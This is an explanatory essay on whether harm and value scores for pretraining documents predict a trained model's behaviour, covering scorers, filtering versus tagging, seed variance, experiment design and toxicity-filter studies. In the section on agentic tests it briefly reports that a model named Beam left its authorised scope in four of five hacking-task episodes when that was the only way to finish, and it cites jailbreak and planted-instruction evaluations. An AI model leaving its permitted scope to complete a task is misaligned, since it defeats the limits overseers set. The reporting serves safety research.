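# Do Value Scores on Pretraining Documents Predict How the Trained Model Behaves?

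## Value scores, model dispositions and prediction

A document value score is a number or label that rates a training document on a value-related attribute, such as how harmful it is, its ethical content, or how it depicts artificial intelligence. Developers and researchers score millions of web pages and use the scores to choose what a language model is trained on. They predict that a model trained on better-scoring text will behave better. Testing that prediction requires measuring a trained model's behaviour.

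In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies and has had no instruction or safety training. Midtraining is a shorter, late stage of pretraining with a changed mix of data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers earn rewards. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, went through 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 950 billion of midtraining before a four-week reinforcement learning run. Value scores are usually applied at the pretraining stage, so the model goes through a good deal of further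 training before the public uses it.

Behaviour here means a model's disposition, its tendency to act or choose in a certain way across many prompts, measured as a rate. A single shocking answer doesn't establish a disposition. If a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 1,000 requests, its disposition to answer harmfully is 4%.

### How a scorer rates billions of pages

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of harm filters, covers the three published families of scorer: word lists, such as the sexual-vocabulary list used to filter the web corpus C4; light statistical classifiers, such as the one included in the Dolma pretraining recipe; and neural networks, such as HateBERT, which was trained to detect abusive language. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), developers usually use a simple heuristic filter that removes a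 small amount of text, such as pages from particular addresses or pages with explicit profanity.

A large language model with a careful prompt can use context that a word list misses, but it costs too much to run on every document. Beam's web crawl still held 97 billion documents after Reflection removed exact duplicates. Developers therefore use the large model to label a sample, then train a small classifier to predict those labels. For *Gaperon* (2025), a French-English model project, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorted 500,000 documents into low, medium and high quality, and a small network was trained to reproduce the ratings. *QuRating* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of text snippets, at a cost of $2,820, and trained a small rater on the results to select text from a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

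Those two scorers grade quality. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) built a scorer for harm in the same way. The Microsoft team wrote a long prompt for GPT-4o and used it to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They used about 258,000 of the labelled pages to build and test HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page. HarmFormer gives each page one of three labels for each of five harms (hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm). A page is safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, topical if it discusses the harm without promoting it, as a news report on a riot or a clinical guide to eating disorders does, and toxic if it promotes the harm.

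*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treats the scoring function, which labels a page, and the selection rule, which determines what to do with it, as separate choices. The choice of rule can matter more than a few points of labeling accuracy. Using the GPT-4o prompt's labels, a rule that drops Toxic pages removes 3.9% of FineWeb. A stricter rule that also drops Topical pages could remove up to another 10.6%, including much of the news and health writing.

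### Four uses of one score

A scorer that rates harm from 0 to 5 might give a 4 to this invented forum post: "My tenant wouldn't leave, so I changed the locks while she was at work and told her the court had ordered it. Worked fine."

A developer who *filters* at a threshold of 3 deletes the post. In a milder variant, the developer keeps the post in the training text but excludes it from the training loss, so the model receives the words as context without learning to produce them.

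*Tagging*, or conditional training, keeps the post and puts a special token for "harmful" in front of it. The model learns the post's content and also learns that posts of this kind follow that token. When people later use the model, the developer puts the token for "harmless" before each prompt to elicit harmless text.

In *rewriting*, a second language model rewrites the post. In the new version, the landlord changes the locks, the tenant sues and wins, and the narrator says that an eviction needs a real court order. This version scores 1. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper about a web corpus, used a similar method for quality, rephrasing weak pages and testing whether the result helped.

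*Upsampling* leaves the lockout post unchanged and raises the share of other text. For example, an account of a lawful eviction might appear three times in the training data, perhaps alongside similar synthetic stories, so that the lockout is a smaller part of what the model learns about landlords. Reflection upsampled by quality. It sorted English web text into twenty tiers, kept the best nine, and repeated the best pages about twice.

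The same score of 4 produces four different training sets, depending on how it is used. Filtering removes the landlord's lie from the training data, while tagging keeps it in full. I would not expect these sets to produce the same model, and success with one use of the score is weak evidence that another will work.

### Agreement with raters and predictive validity

Predictive validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as how well entrance examination marks forecast candidates' later performance. For a document value score, the outcome is the behaviour of a model trained on data chosen using that score.

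Let s(d) be the score of document d and h(d) the label a rater gives it. Accuracy is the agreement between s(d) and h(d) over many documents. For predictive validity, let S(D) be the mean harm score of a whole training set D, and B(D) the rate of bad behaviour in a model trained on D. The score has predictive validity if the difference S(D₁) − S(D₂) forecasts the difference B(D₁) − B(D₂). Samples in this field are small because measuring B once requires training a whole model, whereas every labelled document provides an observation of agreement.

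Mendu and colleagues report how well HarmFormer agrees with the labels in a test set. Its precision on Toxic pages is 0.88, meaning that 88% of the pages it flags carry the Toxic label. Its recall is 0.81, the share of Toxic pages that it catches. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.85. Because the test labels came from the GPT-4o prompt, these scores show that HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels well, but they don't directly measure its agreement with people. The prompt itself was tested against human judgment on 491 pages, which two in-house experts had labelled with fair consistency (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). It matched their labels fairly well, with an F1 of 0.83.

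The F1 scores behind the average also vary widely, from 0.91 for sexual content to 0.51 for hate and violence. Most of the false alarms were pages that merely report a hateful or violent incident, and Mendu and colleagues trace part of that error to the prompt. The prompt's recall on the expert-labelled pages dropped from 0.79 to 0.23 when Gemma 2 27B replaced GPT-4o. HarmFormer's precision fell to 0.64 on a public moderation test set from OpenAI.

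None of this shows whether HarmFormer's scores predict how a trained model behaves, because Mendu and colleagues did not train a language model on the data HarmFormer selected. They list that experiment as future work.

A scorer could agree perfectly with its raters and still have no power to predict the trained model's behaviour, because raters judge how a page would affect a reader, while training uses the page to teach a model which text follows which. A vile page may help a model learn to recognise vile text. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which toxicity filtering reduced both toxic output and the model's ability to identify toxicity. It also cites a finding that aggressive quality filtering can make models worse, since the filter's target is only a proxy for what the developer wants.

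Research on quality scores has gone further into this problem. *Nemotron-CC* compared two well-known quality classifiers and found that they agreed on only 10% of the documents that at least one of them rated high. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) filtered Spanish text with labels from different models, trained models on the results, and concluded from their performance that ranking documents well matters substantially more than accuracy against human labels. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests classifiers directly by filtering the corpus with a given classifier, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens of what remains, and evaluating the model's knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. Testing a value score requires the same experiment with the model's dispositions as the outcome.

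### Four claims about a score

"The score works" can mean any of four things, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. The score matches what raters see in the document.
2. Changing the training data by the score changes the model.
3. The change has the direction and rough size that the score implies.
4. The change exceeds what random removal or a different score produces, and it holds after post-training and on tests unlike the first.

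Suppose a developer filters out every post like the landlord's, and the share of prompts on which the model recommends an illegal lockout falls from 12% to 8%. That result would support claim 2 and the part of claim 3 about the direction of the change. The part about size is harder to test, because a harm score of 4 doesn't correspond to a specific amount of behaviour and hardly any scorer comes with a prediction of how much behaviour should change. If a second model, trained after the same amount of text is deleted at random, also recommends lockouts on 8% of prompts, claim 4 fails because filtering by score had no more effect than random deletion. HarmFormer's published results concern only claim 1.

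### How researchers measure a disposition

Claims 2 to 4 depend on the behavioural test, and every kind of test has blind spots.

In free-generation tests, a model writes text and a judge grades it. Mendu and colleagues built such a test, HAVOC, from 10,376 opening passages taken from web pages. Six base models continued each passage for 200 tokens, and the GPT-4o prompt labelled 26.7% of the results Toxic. The figure was 76% when the opening was itself Toxic, but in those cases the prompt graded the opening and continuation together, so a Toxic opening could get the label whatever the model added. The same prompt also scores the pretraining documents. If a developer used it both to filter the data and to grade the new model, any kind of harmful text it fails to recognise would be missed both times. Judges also make simpler mistakes. During work on *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a multilingual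 safety training project, a judge model sometimes described a text as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict.

In two-choice scenarios, the model doesn't write free text but picks between an acceptable option and one that the designers consider misaligned. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which it picks the misaligned option. Grading is trivial, but the designers wrote both options, and the model might do neither if it could respond freely. The order of the options can also affect the choice. When GPT-3.5 had to choose between two long documents for *QuRating*, it resorted to choosing by position.

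A researcher can also skip the written answer and read off the probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability is

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

and the researcher compares this sum for a good and a bad answer. The method suits base models, which need not follow instructions for it to work, and it registers shifts too small to alter any written reply. For the same reason it can exaggerate. A bad answer may become twice as probable and remain so rare that no user ever sees it. Longer answers also get lower sums, so the comparison depends on wording.

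Agentic tasks, in which the model has tools and takes a series of actions, come closest to deployment. They are expensive to run and often cover only a few episodes. In one exercise in the Beam report, Beam left its authorised scope in 4 of 5 episodes when it could finish a hacking task only by doing so, and in none of 5 when it could finish within scope. Results on agentic tasks also depend on competence as well as disposition. Attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests or adversarial prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer, but in agentic tests it is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Nemotron 3 Ultra had a low rate on Reflection's tests of planted instructions partly because it completed few tasks of any kind.

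### What Reflection measured, and for which score

For Beam, Reflection filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining corpus, removed or redacted personal data, and deferred detectors for individual harms to future models. It reports no accuracy figure for this filtering and no comparison with a model trained on the unfiltered text. The reported evaluation of the base model covers commonsense, knowledge, mathematics, coding and long documents, but not harmful behaviour.

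The finished Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The report's safety conclusion credits filtering, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and red teaming together, and the filter's contribution is unknown. Post-training alone changed these rates considerably. In the model that Reflection trained for safety, reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging this model's behaviour into Beam later reversed part of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance.

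Reflection tested its quality score much more rigorously. On a small hand-picked set of pages, two public classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, separated good pages from bad with scores of 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. On a natural sample of web pages, FineWeb-Edu scored higher. Because agreement with human judgments "does not necessarily predict downstream compute efficiency", Reflection trained a series of models of increasing size for each classifier, using the same English web text and repetition schedule. Models trained with DCLM's classifier would have needed about 1.35 times the computing power to match those trained with Reflection's own. Reflection treated differences below 5% as noise. It also ran a test that sampled the retained pages uniformly, to separate the effect of the schedule from that of the ranking.

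That is close to a test of claim 4, with prediction error on held-out text as the outcome. A similar test of the harm filter would train two models from the same series, one of them on data with the filtered pages put back, and compare their refusals and how they behave when using tools.

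## What a training experiment can show about a score

If Reflection ran that comparison, it would have two models and one difference between them. Testing each model on 10,000 requests instead of 100 would measure each one more precisely, but would still give only one difference. An experiment on a value score tests whether the scores of individual documents predict a disposition of the whole trained model, and each training run produces only one model. The sample size is therefore the number of training runs, not the number of scored pages or test prompts.

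Counting each answer from a single model as a separate trial is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication. The same mistake occurs when someone gives one tank of fish a new feed and another tank the old feed, then counts every fish as a separate trial. Anything odd about a tank, such as its temperature, affects all the fish in it, just as anything odd about a training run can affect all the model's answers.

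To see how much this matters, write the measured rate of bad behaviour in one trained model as

y = μ + u + e,

where μ is the average over all possible runs of the same recipe, u is what this particular run happens to add, and e is the error from testing on a limited number of prompts. Suppose a researcher trains n models on each version of the data (each version is an *arm* of the experiment) and gives every model m prompts. If u has a standard deviation of σ, and p is the rate of bad behaviour, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

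SE = √( 2 [σ² + p(1 − p)/m] / n ).

More prompts shrink only the term containing m. If σ is 5 percentage points, p is 40% and there are 1,000 prompts, then σ² is 25 and the prompt term is 2.4, so using ten times as many prompts would cut the standard error by about 4%. With 1,000 prompts, a researcher who trained one model per arm and left σ out of the formula would find a "significant" difference in 56% of experiments in which the filter had no effect, instead of the intended 5%.

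Test error is still worth reducing because it is easy to reduce. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single sampled answer puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class, while ten or more samples per prompt give 98% reliability. The extra samples measure one model more accurately, but they don't show how a model from another training run of the same recipe would behave.

### What else changes when a filter removes text

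With enough runs, a researcher can show that two arms differ. Attributing the difference to the value score is harder, because deleting the flagged pages also changes the training data in other ways.

Filtering makes the corpus smaller, so training either uses fewer tokens or repeats the remaining pages more often, and both can affect what the model learns. The random-removal control accounts for this by deleting the same number of tokens at random from the comparison corpus and giving both arms the same training length and number of repeats. Removing equal numbers of documents instead would leave the arms with unequal amounts of text if the filter tends to flag long forum threads.

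A very large pool avoids the shortage. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the DCLM classifier that Reflection used as a rival, starts each experiment from a pool with about 57 times as many tokens as the model will read. A filter can discard nearly all of the pool and still leave enough text to train the model in roughly one pass.

An experiment that compares scorers also needs to remove the same amount of text with each one, and using the same score threshold doesn't guarantee that. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, scorers based on Gemma gave the highest marks, followed by those based on Mistral and then Llama, although all of them ranked documents in much the same order (a rank correlation above 0.87). Cutting at a score of 3 would therefore remove different amounts of text depending on the scorer, a problem that cutting at the same percentile would avoid.

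A harm filter also removes information about a subject along with harmful attitudes toward it. Deleting posts that recommend illegal lockouts, for example, removes some of what the model would have learned about deposits, notice periods and bailiffs. The model might then recommend fewer lockouts because it learned little about evictions. Comparing it with a model trained after random removal can't expose this, since random removal thins every topic evenly. The comparison arm has to lose an equal number of tokens from harmless pages on the same topics. Where a topic has too few harmless pages, the researcher can replace each flagged page with an acceptable one on the same subject, so that the topic keeps its share of the corpus and only the attitude changes. Testing both models on tenancy law would reveal any remaining gap in knowledge.

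Writing quality can also confound the experiment. If scam pages and hate forums are also badly written, a harm score partly measures quality, and filtering for quality changes models considerably. In one set of DCLM experiments with 1.4-billion-parameter models, the best quality filter raised the average result on 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. A more capable model may look better behaved because it interprets the test scenario correctly and picks the sensible option. To remove this confound, the researcher sorts pages into bands by quality score and deletes as much from each band in one arm as in the other. An additional arm, filtered by quality alone, would show how much of the improvement a developer could get without value scores.

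Deleting pages also changes the order of the data. Training software packs documents end to end into fixed-length sequences, so removing a page shifts the text after it and changes which pages share a sequence. Experimenters can control for this by replacing each deleted page with a neutral document of the same length and starting both training runs from the same initial weights. Excluding the flagged pages from the training loss also preserves the order, but is a milder treatment than deletion.

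Results can also mislead when the researcher evaluates the model with the same scorer that selected its training data, a problem that recurs in work on tagged pretraining. The scorer misses the same kinds of harm both times, so the measured rate of harm can fall much further than the actual rate. The researcher can instead have people grade the answers, or use a judge built from different labels and a different underlying model. Another option is to test the model on two-choice scenarios, which don't need a judge.

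Finally, the test questions may resemble the training text, especially if it includes rewritten or synthetic documents, which may contain the same situations that the test designers thought of. Li and colleagues checked for such overlap in their capability tests by searching the training set for pages that contained a test question and one of its answer options. They removed the matching text and trained a 7-billion-parameter model again. Its score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Memorised answers therefore don't explain their filter's gains on those two tests.

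String matching will miss a moral dilemma retold with other characters, so tests of values also need a different format from the training data. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) has a suitable design, although it concerns fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Its training data included 594 short descriptions of how a person might act on a given value. The evaluation first used survey questions held out from the same set, then behavioural benchmarks built in other ways. Only a shift on the behavioural benchmarks would support a claim about how the model behaves outside surveys.

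A single comparison corpus can match the filtered one for amount, topic, quality and order. Finding out which of these mattered takes a separate arm for each, with its own full set of training runs.

### How much models from one recipe differ

Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds differ, whichever comparison corpus a researcher chooses. The researcher can only average over this seed variance, and the larger it is, the more runs are needed.

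*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic collection of repeated pretraining runs. It extends Pythia, an existing family of small language models, with nine more versions at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes fifty runs. All used the same text collection and settings, and only the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches varied. Any document value score therefore has the same average, S(D), for all ten models of one size, and predicts no difference between them.

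Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs, except for two runs at the largest size that had sudden spikes in training loss. One such run could easily spoil an experiment with only two or three runs per arm. A fair remedy is for the researcher to set a rule for excluding failed runs before looking at the behaviour.

Individual answers were less stable. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, settled at about 0.5 between two runs of the same size. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. The same may well hold for dispositions, in which case a seemingly revealing answer from one model is weak evidence about its training data.

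The fifty models varied widely on tests of gender bias, the study's closest measure of a value-related disposition. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from the benchmarks, which are small and contain poor items, rather than from real differences in bias. If they are right, better tests would remove some of the apparent seed variance. But they did not test that explanation, and their models had no safety training.

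Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, come much closer to the measurement an experiment on value scores needs. They took three 1-billion-parameter models, pretrained from different seeds, for each of 25 pretraining recipes. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse adversarial requests for harmful content.

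The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The recipe's share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. A single model estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation of the recipes' averages, which was 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues ranked two recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

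Using three base models per recipe reduced the standard error to 1.99 points. Repeating only the safety training takes less compute but does not reduce the variance between pretraining runs. Given the variance shares above, even unlimited repeats from one base model would leave an error of about 2.7 points. The 25 recipes differ in their sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing, which changes the data far more than removing a few per cent of pages for harm, so the data's share of the variance would probably be smaller than 49% for a harm filter.

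Fine-tuning adds variation of its own. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on an ordinary instruction dataset had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared three seeds on tests of cognitive bias, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. Bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a capability benchmark. Some seeds produced almost no bias where others produced a lot, though averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern. A researcher who relies on the noise level of a capability benchmark to decide how many models to train for a study of dispositions will probably train too few.

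### A worked example with assumed numbers

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A corpus has 1,000,000 documents of equal length, and 20,000 of them (2%) have some bad trait. A filter removes 50,000 documents, of which 10,000 are bad. So the filter catches half of the bad documents, and four out of five documents it removes don't have the trait. After filtering, 10,000 of the remaining 950,000 documents (1.05%) are bad.

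Suppose models trained on the full corpus have a misalignment rate of 40%, and that the bad documents cause 10 of those 40 points. Suppose also that the effect is linear, so that halving the share of bad documents halves their contribution. If r is the fraction of bad documents that the filter catches, f the fraction of all documents that it removes, and E the total effect of the bad documents, the expected fall is

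E × (r − f)/(1 − f) = 10 × (0.50 − 0.05)/0.95 ≈ 4.7 points.

The filter helps only to the extent that r exceeds f. Random removal takes out the same fraction of bad documents as of all documents, so the share of bad documents stays at 2%.

With a seed standard deviation of 5 points, the usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs per arm needed to detect this difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level:

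n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5/4.7)² ≈ 18.

A single comparison would then take 36 pretraining runs. In DCLM's standard set-ups, one run takes 240 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,700 hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The experiment would take about 8,600 H100-hours at the smaller size and 133,000 at the larger. About nine runs per arm would be enough if the standard deviation were 3.44 points, as Chang and colleagues found for their measure of refusal.

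With one run per arm, the filtered model would come out worse than the unfiltered one in about a quarter of experiments, even though the filter works. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the expected difference, so small changes in the scorer or in the effect of the documents change it greatly.

| Assumed case (50,000 documents removed each time) | Bad share after filtering | Expected fall, in points | Runs per arm |
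|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer catches all 20,000 bad documents | 0% | 10 | about 4 |
| Scorer catches 10,000 | 1.05% | 4.7 | about 18 |
| Scorer catches 10,000, and bad documents cause only 5 points | 1.05% | 2.4 | about 70 |
| Scorer catches 2,500 | 1.84% | 0.8 | about 630 |
| Random removal catches 1,000 | 2% | 0 | no number is enough |

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose a researcher trains three models per arm in the main example and finds no difference. Even if the researcher knew the seed standard deviation exactly, the 95% interval would run from -8 to 8 points, which includes the true effect of 4.7.

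More runs would narrow the interval, but the result would still have several possible explanations, each calling for a different response. The scorer may have missed most of the bad documents, in which case it needs to be improved. The documents may have been too few, or too weak in their effect, for their removal to matter, in which case the filter should be tested on a corpus with more of the bad text. Or documents of this kind may have no influence on the behaviour at all, which would be a reason to give up on the filter.

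If filtering doesn't change the model's behaviour, further measurements can help show why. People can label a random sample of the corpus, including pages the filter kept, to estimate how many bad documents it missed. An audit of this kind has exposed weaknesses in at least one real scorer. Researchers can also train another model on the corpus with a known quantity of bad documents added. If even a large quantity leaves the behaviour unchanged, a better scorer won't help. If the added documents have a clear effect but filtering has none, the scorer may have missed too many bad documents, or the ordinary corpus may contain too few to matter.

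The assumption of linearity also matters here. A model might learn everything it will learn about a trait from the first 5,000 bad documents. The filter in the example leaves 10,000 in place, so it would have no effect, even though the bad documents cause the full 10 points and removing all of them would eliminate that difference. To distinguish this from a linear effect too small to see, an experiment has to test several doses of bad documents rather than make one comparison at one threshold.

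Small experiments also exaggerate positive results. With three models per arm, a difference must reach about 8 points to be significant, which is 1.7 times the real effect. Any significant improvement would therefore be an overestimate, and a developer who relied on it would expect too much from the filter.

### How researchers test quality filters

Researchers who select pretraining data to improve capabilities already test a score by training a model on documents chosen with it. In DCLM, a participant chooses a model size, selects documents from a shared pool, and trains a model with fixed code and settings. The filter is judged only by the resulting model's performance on up to 53 tasks. Li and colleagues ran 416 such experiments themselves.

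Plausible scores often did worse than simple heuristic rules. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting pages at the 1.4-billion-parameter size, and three of them produced models that scored below the baseline of 27.5, which used only such rules. Choosing pages that many other pages link to gave 26.1. AskLLM, which resembles the prompted scorers for harm because it prompts a language model to assess whether a document is useful for training, reached 28.6. A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words scored highest, at 30.2.

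That classifier's success depended on the examples of good text that Li and colleagues gave it. They trained one version to recognise instruction-and-answer data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and another to recognise Wikipedia articles. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when trained on pages the first version selected and 35.7 when trained on pages the second selected, though few people grading pages for quality would rate forum posts that far above an encyclopaedia.

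Li and colleagues also tested human judgment. People labelled 499 documents for quality, and the annotators were unanimous on 281 of them. Across the filters, agreement with these labels showed no overall correlation with the accuracy of the models trained on the filtered data. Agreement with raters was therefore a poor guide to predictive validity for capability. The same may not hold for harm or ethics, where the raters' concept may be closer to the behaviour that the developer wants to change, but a developer can't assume that agreement with raters implies predictive validity.

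Researchers who study capabilities have advantages that those who study dispositions lack. Li and colleagues built their main measure from 22 tasks that give a steady signal even in small models. They also compared ten data-selection methods at several model sizes. Results at 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with results at 7 billion, and results at 1.4 billion correlated at 0.96. Researchers can therefore use small training runs in place of large ones and repeat experiments with less compute. Dispositions may not carry over from small models to large ones as reliably, and very small models can't follow many of the scenarios used to test dispositions.

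DCLM still does not meet the standard set out above. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs, and they list safety among the subjects their benchmark does not yet cover.

### Selecting documents by the values they express

The most direct test of an ethics score would be to train some models on the highest-scoring natural web documents and others on the lowest-scoring, with the two sets matched for topic, length and writing quality, and then compare the models' behaviour. No published experiment appears to have done this with a rubric for ethics or values, as opposed to toxicity or harm. This conclusion is tentative, because the literature on data selection is large and such a comparison could be in the appendix of a paper on another subject.

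Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, propose a method that would come close. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides human values into ten basic kinds, such as power, tradition and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle so that values on opposite sides tend to conflict. They put questions from the World Values Survey to a language model and convert its answers into ten numbers, one for each value. These numbers give the model's position in a ten-dimensional space, and a developer can choose a target position for it.

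The paper recommends continued pretraining on a selected corpus for values that are hard to change with less resource-intensive methods. A developer would place each candidate document in the same space as the target, keep those within a chosen distance of it, and reduce the number that support the opposite orientation. But the paper's formula converts answers on a survey scale, which web pages don't have, so a developer would first have to build and check a scorer that gives each page its ten numbers.

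Zhang and colleagues report no model trained in this way. Their experiments cover prompting, step-by-step reasoning and two forms of fine-tuning, tested on ten values in each of two models. In one of the twenty cases, the value of tradition in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of these methods moved the model far enough, so the procedure assigned the case to pretraining by default. A table in the paper gives the pretraining category a match rate of 100% because the other methods failed again on a second dataset in that single case.

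If someone runs this experiment, the survey shouldn't be the only test. Training on a corpus full of pages that praise tradition may teach a model to agree with survey statements about tradition without changing how it behaves in other situations. The comparison corpus would need pages on the same subjects, such as religion, family and national history, that are further from the target.

The closest evidence so far comes from fine-tuning. *Model vs. User* (2026) cites three studies in which fine-tuning on text annotated with Schwartz's values shifted models towards a target profile. Such text can therefore change a model's expressed values when it is concentrated at the end of training. A pretraining filter changes a small share of a far larger and more varied mixture, and post-training follows, so the size of the shift in fine-tuning is weak evidence of how much the filter would change the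 model.

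## Toxicity filters and known doses of toxic text

Researchers have trained models on data containing different amounts of toxic text and measured how often the models then produce toxic text. The same experiment is still missing for broader scores of ethics or values. Most of the toxicity experiments rely on one scorer, Perspective, an online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective's score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

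The experiments from before 2025 used small base models with no safety training. More recent work adds post-training, after which the effect of toxic text can reverse.

### GPT-2 and the extremes of the web

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 150,000 web documents from the least toxic 2%, as scored by Perspective. They trained a second copy on as many documents from the most toxic 2%. Each model completed 100,000 sentence openings, 25 times each. For harmless openings, the chance that at least one of the 25 completions had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more was 48% with the original GPT-2, 23% after training on the least toxic documents and 77% after training on the most toxic. Another copy, trained on random documents that each began with a toxicity label, stayed close to the original at 44%, so extra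 training alone probably doesn't explain the drop to 23%.

The score correctly predicted the direction of the change in toxicity, but Perspective scores were used both to select the documents and to grade the completions. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on web documents but only 80% on text written by GPT-2. Perspective also tends to give higher toxicity scores to writing that resembles African American English, so some of the apparent fall in toxicity could be a change in dialect.

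### Five thresholds on two corpora

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered the data before pretraining. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 (without its usual profanity filter) and the Pile, a mix of 22 sources that include books, code and academic papers. All the models went through the same number of training steps, so those trained on filtered data processed as much text as the others, but from a smaller pool.

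The toxicity filters removed documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 on Perspective. For comparison, a word-list filter removed every document containing a listed obscenity, and an inverse filter removed the least toxic documents in C4, those that scored below 0.06.

To measure toxic generation, Longpre and colleagues gave the base models openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and a set of templates about gender, race and religion, then graded the completions with Perspective. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model to classify posts from three datasets of hateful or offensive language. The table shows the average percentage change on each kind of test from a model trained on the full corpus.

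| Documents removed | C4 kept | C4 toxic generation | C4 identification | Pile kept | Pile toxic generation | Pile identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | -0.7 | 99.1% | -1.9 | -0.5 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | -9.0 | -0.9 | 97.4% | -9.2 | -0.9 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | -23.8 | -1.6 | 90.8% | -18.1 | -1.0 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | -35.0 | -1.8 | 80.7% | -26.7 | -1.6 |
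| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | -52.1 | -5.2 | 60.1% | -31.1 | -2.7 |
| Any listed obscenity | 78.6% | -25.6 | -1.8 | 70.7% | -28.0 | -1.6 |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | not run | not run | not run |

Toxic generation fell further with each stricter filter threshold from 0.9 down. The model trained on the full C4 produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts for about 41.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on data filtered at the 0.3 threshold.

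No model in the study was trained on a random subset of the corpus, which is a serious gap because the strictest toxicity filter removed two-fifths of the text. A quality filter that removed more than half of C4 serves as a partial control. The model trained on the remaining text did not produce less toxic output, so losing text can't by itself explain the toxicity filter's effect.

The scores were a worse guide to the size of the effect. Removing the 2.3% of C4 that scored above 0.95, which should be the worst documents, had no effect on average, while removing the next 2.8% cut toxic generation by 9%. The Pile shows a similar jump. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact steps are uncertain, but a developer who deletes only the most extreme pages may see little change.

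Filtering C4 with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxicity nearly as much as the word list did, while deleting 14% of the data instead of 21%. Perspective had an advantage, though, because it also scored the results.

The same Perspective threshold may also mean different things in different studies. About 24% of C4 scored above 0.5 here, whereas Gehman and colleagues found that about 2% of OpenWebText, a corpus of pages linked from Reddit, scored 0.5 or more. The corpora differ, but Jigsaw can also change the scorer over time, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

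### Why filtering weakens recognition

All twelve models trained on toxicity-filtered text were worse at identifying toxicity than the model trained on the same corpus unfiltered. The model trained on C4 with the least toxic part removed was better at identifying toxicity than the model trained on all of C4.

A likely reason is that writing insults and recognising them draw on the same knowledge. To predict the next word of a racist joke, a model has to learn which groups such jokes target and which phrases make them insulting. That knowledge also helps it classify jokes it has never seen. A model pretrained on few such jokes has to learn this from the fine-tuning examples, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning did not close the gap.

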